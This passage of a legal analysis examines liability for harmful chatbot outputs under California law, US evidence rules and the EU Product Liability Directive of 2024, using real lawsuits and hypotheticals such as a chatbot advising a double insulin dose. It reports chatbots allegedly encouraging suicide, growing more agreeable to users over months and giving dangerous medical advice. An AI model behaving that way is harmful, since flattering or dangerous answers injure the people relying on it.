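The chat log is the record Ferris most needs to keep. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, so if Ferris deletes his out of embarrassment and waits two months to see a lawyer, the log may be gone. A court can order OpenAI to stop erasing data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered it to keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and others wanted them for a copyright suit. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy. The duty to keep new outputs ended that September.

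An injured person who was not the user has a harder time getting the chat logs. Adam Raine's parents could quote his chats at length. The estate of Suzanne Adams had conversations that Soelberg posted on social media, and it alleges that OpenAI declined to give it the full history, Fortune (2025) reported. Courts can order disclosure quickly when they see an emergency. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until April 17 to hand over a man's chat logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend, who feared for her safety and had sued only the week before.

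Model weights are easy to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The filters, search tools and serving software around it are harder to keep working. So far, no court in the California cases appears to have ordered anyone to preserve or produce GPT-4o itself, and the freeze on discovery motions was in effect when OpenAI retired the model.

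In California, a company must preserve evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. A jury may infer that evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately suppressed it, but California law gives some protection to a company that loses electronic records through routine operation in good faith. Similarly, a federal judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. So if the vendor overwrites version C in week nine, before anyone has complained, Ferris probably can't obtain the version or have the vendor penalised for losing it. A letter asking the vendor to preserve the four versions, their prompts and his logs would have cost him very little.

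California's consumer-expectation test makes losing the old version less damaging to plaintiffs, because a jury can find a defect from how the product behaved, which the chat log shows. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI would object that *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) reserves the test for cases where ordinary people have definite expectations about a product's safety. People do expect a chatbot not to help a child plan his death, but they may have no clear expectation about how it should handle a delusion over several months.

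The other feature helps plaintiffs more. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, the California Supreme Court held that under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The court thought this fair because the maker has most of the relevant evidence. A vendor that has thrown away version C and its test results would have to meet that burden without them.

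The claim about proof is therefore strong if Ferris lost his chats and nobody complained in time, but much weaker if he saved them. With a log, he can show what the chatbot wrote and try to persuade a jury that it led him to act. If he succeeds, then in California the vendor needs the old records at least as much as he does.

### Whether a jury may hear about later safeguards

OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks on August 4, 2025, and parental controls at the end of September. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company added ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, in August 2026. A plaintiff would like to show a jury these changes and ask why Adam Raine had none of these protections.

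In federal court, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a party from using measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning, if those measures would have made the injury less likely. The rule exists mainly to avoid discouraging repairs. A judge may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, showing that it was.

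A vendor can usually prevent that exception from applying by conceding that the later safety measure was feasible. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a case about a snow thrower, the manufacturer accepted that it could have added safety devices and argued only that they were not worth their drawbacks. The Ninth Circuit held that feasibility was not in dispute, so the trial court should have excluded evidence of the devices added later. OpenAI could likewise concede that parental controls were feasible. It would have more trouble avoiding the exception if one of its engineers testified that nobody knew how to make GPT-4o safer.

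California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars evidence of later repairs only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when his off-road vehicle went into a canyon blamed its aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer switched to iron after the accident. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because strict liability does not depend on negligence or culpable conduct. It also doubted that a mass producer would forgo a safety improvement, and risk "innumerable additional lawsuits", just to keep evidence of it from a jury. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court applied the same rule to warnings added after an accident.

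The court's reasoning applies well to ChatGPT. A company with hundreds of millions of users would be reckless to withhold a safeguard from all of them to improve its position in one trial. *Ault* may still discourage vendors from being frank about changes, since they can ship the same safeguard with a vaguer release note.

In *Raine*, the jury could therefore consider the parental controls on the two strict liability claims, but not as proof of negligence on the other two. The judge would tell jurors to keep these purposes separate, which may be difficult. How the jury may use this evidence also depends on the disputed question of whether ChatGPT is a product. If Schulman decides that it is a service, the strict liability claims fail, *Ault* no longer applies, and section 1151 bars the use of the later safeguards to prove negligence.

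For the same reason, the courts hearing the two suits over the Connecticut deaths may admit different evidence, although both suits blame the same model and the same conversations. Adams's estate, in state court, can rely on *Ault* for strict liability. Soelberg's estate, in federal court, is subject to Rule 407 on every claim.

Neither rule covers updates made *before* the injury. The alleged loosening of February 2025 came two months before Adam died, so neither rule limits his parents' use of it. Ferris can also tell the jury about the filter in version D, which the vendor added six days before his stroke. Because OpenAI keeps updating one product, the same safeguard can be a later repair in one case and part of the original design in another. Parental controls came five months after Adam Raine's death but about seven months before Mathias Habib's. No repair rule therefore applies to them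 in Habib's case, and the argument will be about whether they were good enough. Rule 407 also doesn't cover the break reminders in the suit by Soelberg's estate, because OpenAI announced them the day before he killed his mother.

A company's own account of what went wrong may also be admissible. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Such a statement is an analysis rather than a repair, and some federal appeals courts, including the First Circuit in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), have held that Rule 407 does not cover such analyses.

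### What a later improvement proves

Once the evidence is before a jury, the plaintiff must still show that it proves a defect. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians had found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. A plaintiff would call this proof that GPT-4o was defective. The vendor's best reply is that it proves only that GPT-5 is better. Every good manufacturer improves its products, and if each improvement proved the previous version defective, every product would become defective as soon as its successor appeared.

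That reply is correct in a negligence case, where the question is what a careful company would have done with the knowledge it had in April 2025. It is less complete under strict liability. In *Barker*, the California court allowed a jury to decide "through hindsight" that a design carried too much preventable danger, although the danger must have been preventable when the maker sold the product. A ladder is not defective just because an alloy invented after the sale would have made it stronger, but it may well be defective if the maker had a stronger alloy in its warehouse at the time.

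The strength of the reply therefore depends on what the improvement required. OpenAI could not have given Adam Raine GPT-5, which came out four months after he died. But parental controls and break reminders needed no new model, and before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. OpenAI can still argue that a flat refusal might leave someone with nobody to talk to, and a jury might agree. That argument defends the choice it made in 2024, however, and adding safeguards quickly in 2025 does not strengthen it. The claim about repair protects OpenAI from some evidence in some courts, but it does not end the case of anyone the earlier version had already harmed.

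## Defects introduced by updates: the EU Product Liability Directive of 2024

It is unclear how the US rule that a defect must exist at the time of sale applies to a constantly updated chatbot. EU legislation has settled much of this question. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products. A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot escape this liability by proving that a later update introduced the defect.

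The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that a company first supplies in the EU after December 8, 2026, so no court has applied it yet. Member states have to write its rules into their own laws, and an injured person sues under those laws. Its articles contain the binding rules. The recitals, numbered explanations printed before the articles, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

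### Whether a chatbot is software or a service

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product, so EU courts can skip much of the argument the Florida court had to work through in *Garcia*. Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers. Software is covered whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The directive also covers a chatbot that a vendor offers free of charge in the course of business. Free and open-source software is excluded only if its supply is not commercial, and recital 14 usually counts supplying software in exchange for personal data as commercial.

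A vendor could still argue that its chatbot is a service that supplies information. Recital 17 excludes services as such, and recital 13 excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (June 2026) examines both arguments. The institute, a non-profit based in Vienna, says its earlier drafts influenced the directive, but its opinions do not bind any court. It wrote this one because it expects cases like those against OpenAI and Meta to reach Europe.

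On services, the institute compares software with a car. Someone who drives her own car is using a product, while someone who takes a taxi is buying a service from a company that uses the car. To decide whether the vendor or the individual is using a piece of software, the institute tentatively proposes four criteria:

1. Who chose this particular software for the task, instead of some other means?
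2. Who decides when and how often to run it?
3. Who enters the prompts or other data?
4. Who is mainly responsible for overseeing and assessing the output?

One of its examples is a person who uses a companion chatbot to ease loneliness and get advice. The chatbot strongly suggests suicide, and she is severely injured attempting it. The institute concludes that she is the user and that the chatbot is a product. But when a hospital uses AI to look for cancer in a patient's tissue, the hospital is the user, and the patient receives a service from the hospital. The AI is still a product in a claim against its developer.

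Constant updating lets vendors argue that the first criterion makes their product a service. A taxi passenger does not choose the vehicle, which the institute treats as a sign of a service, and a ChatGPT user does not choose the model when OpenAI replaces it under the same name. The institute acknowledges that updates and cloud servers can make it hard to separate supplying software from using it. But the user still chose the chatbot over a search engine or a doctor, and the other three criteria also point to her as the one using the software. The criteria may fit less well when an AI agent works for hours without anyone checking its steps.

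If a court classed the chatbot as a service, the institute sees two other ways to hold the vendor liable. One relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which a hospital had prepared a defective fluid for a patient's treatment at another hospital run by the same local authority. The EU's Court of Justice held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation, although nobody had marketed it. By analogy, a vendor that builds a model and uses it to provide a service could be liable as the model's manufacturer. The other relies on the app that a user installs to reach the chatbot. The app is clearly a product, and the service behind it might count as a "related service", a digital service without which the app cannot perform one of its functions. The directive treats such a service as a component of the product.

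The institute is not confident about either, and leaves it to the Court of Justice to decide whether *Veedfald* extends to software that is closely interwoven with a service and whether the argument from the app is too far-fetched. The Court will also have to distinguish software from services, because the directive does not define software.

### Whether an answer is only information

The vendor would also argue, relying on *Krone* (2021), that a chatbot merely communicates bad advice when it tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine. In that case, an Austrian newspaper advised readers in its health column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court of Justice refused to apply product liability because the newspaper had merely communicated bad advice.

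The institute reads *Krone* more narrowly. In its view, the exception protects software that displays information someone has put into it, but not information that the software generates. It gives three versions of the horseradish story, all set on a social network:

- The network's AI shows a user someone else's post, in which a typing error has turned eight minutes into eight hours. The network is not liable, just as a publisher would not be.
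- The AI writes its own recipe from several sources and gives the time as eight hours. The network is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system.
- Many posts give the correct time, but faulty training has made the AI show only those with the longest treatment. The AI has written nothing, yet the institute again attributes the injury to the way the AI works.

On this reading, the user who took the wrong dose has a claim if the chatbot composed the advice. He probably has none if it quoted a website word for word, unless he can show that the chatbot's system for selecting sources was badly designed. The institute does not discuss a chatbot that accurately summarises one mistaken page, where the software generated the sentence but somebody else made the error. American courts face nearly the same problem under Section 230.

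The institute's distinction is sensible, because a model that invents a dose has failed at the task its vendor built it for. But a vendor can fairly reply that newspaper readers and chatbot users are both harmed by believing what they read, and that recital 13 excludes information regardless of who or what wrote it. Until the Court of Justice rules, this reply is probably a vendor's best argument against claims over a single harmful answer. It is much weaker against a claim that the chatbot lacked an age check or failed to end a dangerous conversation.

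### Control after release

The directive's treatment of updates depends on whether the manufacturer controls the product. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it makes or approves changes to the product, including updates, or if it is merely able to supply them. A vendor that runs a chatbot on its own computers keeps control until it switches the chatbot off.

The definition is harder to apply to a model that developers download, such as Google's Gemma. Google could argue that it no longer controls the downloaded copies because it cannot update them. A developer who substantially modifies a copy outside Google's control and then offers it to others becomes its manufacturer under Article 8.

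A manufacturer's control over a product affects which version a court judges. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including when the product reached the market. If the manufacturer kept control afterwards, the court instead considers when that control ended. A vendor usually still controls a hosted chatbot when someone is harmed, and the directive does not specify what a court should do then. The most natural reading is that the court judges the version that caused the harm by the safety people were entitled to expect when the harm occurred.

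Control also limits a manufacturer's defences. Article 11(1)(c) frees a manufacturer that proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. A ladder's maker could use this defence after a customer had sawn off a rung. But under Article 11(2), the manufacturer loses the defence if the defect is due to one of the following and is within its control:

- a related service, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system;
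- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates that are necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

Tom Ferris, the hypothetical teacher who had a stroke after discussing his heart pills with four versions of a chatbot, would have a much simpler case under this rule. The first version was safe, but that would not help the vendor in the EU, because the vendor controlled every later update. Ferris would still have to prove that one of those updates made the chatbot unsafe and caused his stroke.

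If the vendor had never added a filter for medical advice, Ferris could try the third exception. The vendor would answer that recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity issue and creates no duty to supply them. The article's wording is broader, since it refers to maintaining safety in general. Ferris might not need this exception, because he could argue that the model that gave the advice was defective software.

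A vendor might also blame a defect on what its model learned after release. Article 7 requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning, and recital 32 states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The European Law Institute therefore thinks that a hazardous ability to learn can itself be a defect that existed from the start. This reasoning should also cover a chatbot that stores memories of a user and becomes more agreeable over months of conversation.

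Strict liability under the directive does not depend on what a vendor knew, so a vendor cannot avoid it by arguing that its knowledge of an earlier version does not carry over to a new one. The closest thing to an exception is the "development risk defence" in Article 11(1)(e), which covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of science and technology at the time. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a vendor gains nothing by keeping complaints from its engineers. The relevant period can also include the time after release when the vendor still controls the product. If researchers publish a weakness three months after a chatbot's release and the vendor is still running it, the defence may fail.

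The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and testers can discover a language model's tendency to give dangerous advice without predicting each answer. Vendors would therefore make weak use of it by arguing that nobody can predict a particular sentence from the model. The defence will also not be available everywhere. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany and eight other states had chosen to keep it, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

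### Warnings and later improvements

A disclaimer protects a vendor much less under the directive than it protected OpenAI in Georgia. Under Recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so one well-informed user's beliefs make little difference. Article 15 also prevents a vendor from limiting its liability through its terms of use.

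In the California case over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI blamed misuse and cited its terms of use. Under recital 31 of the directive, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the recital mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. A court applying the directive would probably give such terms little weight.

Warnings still matter in two ways. Under Article 7, whether a product is defective depends partly on how the manufacturer presents it, so a chatbot sold for writing fiction may not have to be as reliable on medicines as one sold for health advice. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A user who ignored a warning about a specific dose could therefore receive less compensation. Ignoring a general disclaimer that appears under every answer would be weaker evidence of fault.

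The vendor's better argument is that the public is not entitled to expect a chatbot that never errs. The European Law Institute observes that software errors seem to be constant and largely unavoidable, and that causing damage doesn't by itself make a product defective. It leaves national courts to decide whether people are entitled to expect that a chatbot will not encourage suicide. It also describes an unresolved dispute over whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, as American courts do. But an injured person might not have to propose a safer design. The institute thinks Article 7 can be read to require only that the danger exists and that people can reasonably expect its absence.

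Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one, including an update, exists. OpenAI's report that GPT-5 gives better answers would therefore not be enough to prove that GPT-4o was defective. Unlike the American rules on later repairs, however, Article 7(3) does not bar a court from considering the improvement alongside other evidence.

Article 7 requires courts to consider recalls and other safety interventions, whether by a public authority or the manufacturer, when deciding if a product is defective. Recital 34 adds that these interventions do not create a presumption of a defect. If a vendor withdraws a version within days because it is encouraging users to act dangerously, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the withdrawal may limit the number of people who get hurt. But someone already injured could argue that it was a safety intervention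 and use it as evidence, alongside their chat log and test results.

### Proving a defect in a version that is gone

An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But Article 9 of the directive gives her help that many European legal systems have not offered before. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The vendor can also ask for her evidence, which would normally include her chats.

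According to recital 42, the evidence can include documents the vendor must create by compiling its records. Ferris could therefore ask for a list showing which version answered each of his messages. States are applying the rule differently. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft expressly allows orders for newly compiled documents, while Finland's limits orders to how existing evidence is presented and rules out enforcing them with fines.

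Article 10 allows courts to presume a defect in several situations, unless the vendor proves otherwise. They can do so when the vendor fails to disclose evidence it should have disclosed. They can also do so when the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which under recital 46 includes products that lack legally required logs of their operation. A third situation is an "obvious malfunction", such as the recital's example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot's mistakes are seldom so obvious, because a wrong dose can appear in a fluent, plausible answer. The European Law Institute notes that courts need some idea of what the product should never do before they can identify such a malfunction. Telling a user to take ten times the safe dose may well qualify as one.

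The most useful presumption for AI cases is in Article 10(4). It applies if, despite disclosure, the injured person faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical complexity. She then has to show only that the defect, or the link, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity and says she need not explain the AI system's inner workings. The presumption can lower the burden of proof considerably, because many national courts otherwise require a high degree of probability. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this presumption easier to obtain, and that it is unclear whether the directive permits this.

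The directive does not require vendors to keep old versions. A vendor that overwrote a version before anyone complained could argue that it is withholding nothing, since Article 9 covers only evidence at its disposal, and the first presumption would then probably not apply. But the loss would strengthen the injured person's argument that proof is excessively difficult, and the vendor would have to rebut the resulting presumption without the version or its test results. Keeping poor records is therefore a considerable risk for the vendor if the user has a chat log. Without a log, the user may be unable to show even that a defect was likely, and the claim about proof still has some force.

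Causation is also difficult to establish, because a chatbot usually does harm by persuading someone to act. Under Article 10(3), courts presume a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. National law determines whether a person's own decision breaks that link. The institute cites earlier principles that treat people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of how the software operates, but courts don't have to follow those principles.

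### A chatbot released in November 2026 and updated in February 2027

The new rules do not apply to products already on the market before December 9, 2026, which Article 21 keeps under the 1985 directive. (The new directive originally covered products placed on the market *after* December 9, which left products released that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to December 8.) Many chatbots in use today therefore fall under the 1985 directive, unless an update has made them new products.

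Suppose a vendor releases a chatbot in the EU on November 16, 2026. Lena Vogt, a diabetic in Munich, starts using it that week. The vendor updates it on February 10, 2027. On March 5, she asks what to do about a missed insulin dose, the chatbot tells her to double the next one, and she ends up in hospital. The November version would have told her to call her doctor.

Under recital 40, if a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly supplied at the time of the modification. The outcome for Vogt therefore depends on whether the February update substantially modified the product.

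| | Minor update | Substantial update |
|---|---|---|
| Law that applies | National law based on the 1985 directive | National law based on the 2024 directive |
| Is the chatbot a product? | Uncertain | Yes, unless a court calls it a service or its answer mere information |
| Can the vendor argue that the defect came after release? | Yes | No |
| Help with evidence | Only what older national law provides | Disclosure and presumptions |
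| Ten-year limit starts | November 16, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

If the update was minor, the vendor's argument about timing is strong. The 1985 directive contains the same defence for later defects without the exceptions for software, and the vendor can show that the chatbot was safe in November. Vogt could still sue for negligence under German law, but she would have to prove that the vendor was careless.

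Article 4 has two ways of deciding whether a modification is substantial. If EU or national product safety rules already define the term for the product, their definition applies. Under *Recital 128* of the EU's AI Act, for example, a high-risk AI system becomes a new system if a change may affect its compliance with the Act or if its intended purpose changes. Changes that come from continued learning do not count if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. Ordinary chatbots are often not high-risk systems.

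Without such a definition, an update has to meet two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk.

Vogt's injury could be the same whether the February update is minor or substantial. If the vendor adjusts the chatbot's tone and, as a side effect, the chatbot less often tells users to consult a doctor, the update is probably minor. The risk has increased, but the chatbot does the same things as before. If the vendor instead adds a health feature that calculates doses, although its November risk assessment was based on the chatbot refusing such questions, the update is probably substantial, because it changes both the product's purpose and the danger it poses.

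The condition about the risk assessment gives vendors an incentive to predict changes as broadly as possible. A vendor could write in its assessment that it expects to replace the model every few weeks and add features of every kind, including medical ones, and then argue that it had foreseen each later change. A court should be reluctant to accept such a vague prediction as a risk assessment. The document could also hurt the vendor, because it would show that the vendor expected people to ask about their medicines.

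Vogt would have other arguments even if the update was minor. The directive treats updates as components, and the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable for it. She could argue that the vendor first supplied the defective component in February. If a court accepted this, nearly every harmful update after December 8 would come under the new rules, which fits poorly with the directive's special treatment of substantial modifications. If she had opened her account in January 2027, she could also argue that the vendor first supplied the product *to her* under the new law. EU product safety law usually goes by when each individual item was first supplied, rather than when the model line was, but it is unclear what counts as an individual item when everyone uses the same hosted chatbot.

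This gap will matter less over time. If the vendor had released the chatbot in January 2027, the new rules would apply to both versions of the February update, because Article 11(2) covers updates of any size. Vendors also release new models often, and a separately offered model is easier to describe as a new product than as a modification. For the next year or two, though, a vendor facing a claim like Vogt's has good reason to describe its updates as small, even if it advertises them as major.

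The size of an update will still matter for time limits. Under Article 16, an injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Article 17 sets an outer limit of ten years from when the product reached the market, or 25 years if a physical injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but smaller updates do not (recital 58).

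As a result, if a vendor released a chatbot in January 2027 and changed it only through small updates, no one could bring a new claim over it under the directive from January 2037, even if an update in 2038 injured someone. A chatbot is unlikely to change so little in a decade. But the directive does not explain whether many small updates can add up to a substantial modification, and a vendor could point out that the definition refers to one modification at a time.

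### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Many will be late, but Germany will be on time. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag, 2026), was due for a final vote on October 8, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). A press release the next day, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that parliament had passed it. On December 1, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from December 9.

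Hungary adopted its law first, in December 2025, and Lithuania followed in June 2026, according to Reed Smith. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Croatia and Slovakia. In late November, it listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as having drafts but no law. In August, Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, and only early progress in France.

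The delay matters because a person generally cannot rely on a directive in a suit against a private company. If Vogt lived in Warsaw and Poland still had no implementing law in March 2027, she would have to sue under the existing Polish rules and ask the court to interpret them in line with the directive as far as possible. However, a late law may apply retroactively. Bulgaria's draft would cover products placed on the market after December 8 even if parliament passes it later.

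### Harm that the directive does not cover

Article 6 limits compensation to death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and recital 21 refers to harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Ordinary anxiety or humiliation doesn't qualify. Property used only for work is excluded, and so are data used even partly for work. A freelance photographer whose AI assistant deletes his clients' pictures would therefore have no claim for the lost data, though someone who loses family photographs in the same way may have one.

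The directive therefore does little for most people whom AI products have falsely accused. If a chatbot tells Ellen Marsh's clients in the EU that she went to prison for embezzlement, and they leave, neither her lost income nor the damage to her reputation is covered on its own, because recital 24 excludes pure economic loss and Article 6 does not mention reputation. If the accusation made her clinically depressed, she could claim for the illness and the earnings she lost because of it, but she would have to persuade a court that a false statement about her made the chatbot *unsafe*. Wolf River Electric could not claim at all, because only natural persons can.

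The same recital excludes privacy violations and discrimination. To claim under the directive, the women in Grok's images would need to show a recognised psychological injury, and Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about false personal data would still fall under the GDPR. The directive does not affect such claims under other laws, but outside data protection they often require proof that the vendor was at fault. The European Commission has withdrawn its companion proposal to make fault easier to prove.

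## The withdrawn EU directive on fault-based liability for AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, COM(2022) 496, in September 2022 as a companion to what became the 2024 product directive. It would have helped claimants suing under national fault rules, including many whom the product directive leaves out, such as companies and people who lose only income. They would still have had to prove fault, meaning intentional or careless wrongdoing, whereas strict product liability requires a defect instead. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

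### Disclosure and a presumption

Article 3 of the proposal, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have let a court order a vendor, or a business using its product, to disclose evidence about a specific high-risk AI system. The AI Act sets strict rules for such systems, which include software that screens job applicants. An injured person could have asked for the order before suing, if the company had refused her request and she had enough evidence for a plausible claim. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed a breach of the duty the evidence concerned, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

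Article 4 dealt with a different problem. Suppose a vendor trains a system on poor data, and the system later produces a harmful output. An outsider can hardly show that better data would have led to a different output. The court would have presumed that link if the injured person established three things:

1. The company broke a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of harm.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
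3. The output caused the harm.

Only certain breaches of the AI Act counted against the vendor of a high-risk system, including using poor training data and failing to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system immediately. For other AI systems, including many ordinary chatbots, Article 3 did not provide for disclosure, and the presumption applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

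The proposal would have created no new right to compensation. As the European Commission explained in its memorandum, national law would have continued to define fault and the harms that deserve compensation. Depending on the country, those harms could include discrimination and violations of dignity or private life. Individuals, companies, heirs, insurers and organisations acting for several injured people could all have used the proposal.

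### A rejected job application

Digital Policy Alert gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example of what the proposal would have covered. Suppose Inès Faure, an accountant in Lyon, applies for a job in January 2027. The employer's screening software automatically rejects applicants who score below 60 out of 100, and Faure scores 54. In March the vendor replaces that version of the software, and in June she applies again with the same CV and passes. She suspects that the vendor trained the old version on past hires who had rarely taken career breaks like the three years she took off to care for her father. She wants damages from the vendor.

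The table assumes that the AI Act's duties for recruitment software began in August 2026, as originally planned.

| What Faure must establish | Without the proposal | With the proposal | AI Act record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor broke a duty | She proves it with whatever evidence national procedure gets her | She proves it, but can ask for disclosure; if the vendor defies an order, the court presumes the breach | Technical documentation on the training data |
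| The breach affected her score | She proves it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely | The log identifying the version, and the description of later changes |
| The score cost her the job | She proves it | She proves it | The employer's log of the score |
| The size of her loss | She proves it | She proves it | None |

The proposal would have helped her most with the second step. Without it, her expert would want to run the application through the old version twice, with and without the career break, and compare the scores. If the vendor has overwritten that version, nobody can run the test. Under the proposal, the vendor would have had to show that its poor data made no difference to her score, which would have been hard if it had not kept the old version.

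A vendor with good records could have avoided the presumption. Under Article 4(4), it did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to document their systems and disclose that documentation. Faure would then have had to run the test, with access to what she needed to run it.

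The presumption did not extend to the third step, where she may well lose most of her compensation. French courts compensate a lost chance in proportion to its size. If applicants who passed the screen had a one in five chance of getting the job, and the job would have been worth €15,000 more to her, she could expect about €3,000. An expert could easily cost more than that, so the provision allowing organisations to sue on behalf of several people might have mattered more to her than the presumption.

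### Records, and who makes the decision

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both vendors and businesses that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Vendors must keep technical documentation, including a description of relevant system changes, for ten years. Faure's log could therefore be deleted in July, a month after her second application, but the documents describing the March update should still exist. The Act does not expressly require vendors to keep old model weights.

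It also gives injured people no right to see these records. The proposal would have given them one, and they could have requested disclosure before suing. But Article 3(3) allowed orders to *preserve* evidence only after they had sued. A vendor that updated its product often could have overwritten the old version in between, and the presumption for defying an order covered only evidence still at the vendor's disposal. French law is better on this point because a judge can order measures to preserve evidence before any lawsuit.

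A more serious limit, in recital 15, is that the proposal was not meant to cover harm from "a human assessment followed by a human act or omission" where the AI had only given information or advice. If a recruiter had looked at Faure's score of 54 and then rejected her, the vendor could have argued that the proposal did not apply. The Commission reasoned that when a person makes the decision, causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is true of the link between the score and the rejection, but the recruiter may know no more than Faure about why the software gave her 54.

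The same recital would have given chatbot vendors a strong argument, because a user who takes ten times the safe dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice has also made a decision. A court might still have allowed the user's claim, since Article 2 referred simply to damage "caused by an output". Even so, the proposal suited automatic decisions much better than answers that persuade a user to act.

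The proposal required fault, so the vendor's knowledge would have mattered more than under the product directive. If other applicants had complained about career breaks in November, the vendor could hardly have presented its March update as a prompt repair. If nobody had complained, the update would have been a good defence against a claim that the vendor corrected the system too slowly, but not against a claim that it trained the system on poor data. The employer could also have been at fault, for instance if it had failed to monitor the software as the instructions required or to suspend it where appropriate. The 2022 text already covered such failures, and a July 2024 revision, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), listed failure to monitor or suspend a high-risk system as a separate breach.

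### Why the Commission withdrew it

The proposal was a compromise. The Commission received 233 responses to a public consultation in 2021 and 2022. Consumer organisations, citizens and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate, although smaller firms were fairly open to easing the burden of proof. The Commission chose presumptions that a defendant could rebut, which it called the "least interventionist tool", and planned to reconsider strict liability five years after the rules took effect. Two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commission argued that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available.

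The compromise satisfied few people. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* warned businesses that the presumptions could "tilt the balance firmly in claimants' favour". Governments showed little interest, and some people questioned whether the EU needed the proposal once the new product rules covered software, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Axel Voss, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, also worried about overlap but thought the product rules left enough "loopholes" to justify continuing. Parliament's research service wanted to go further and in September 2024 recommended covering general-purpose AI, which includes the models behind chatbots, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. But Parliament's consumer protection committee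 called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asked the committee in charge to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

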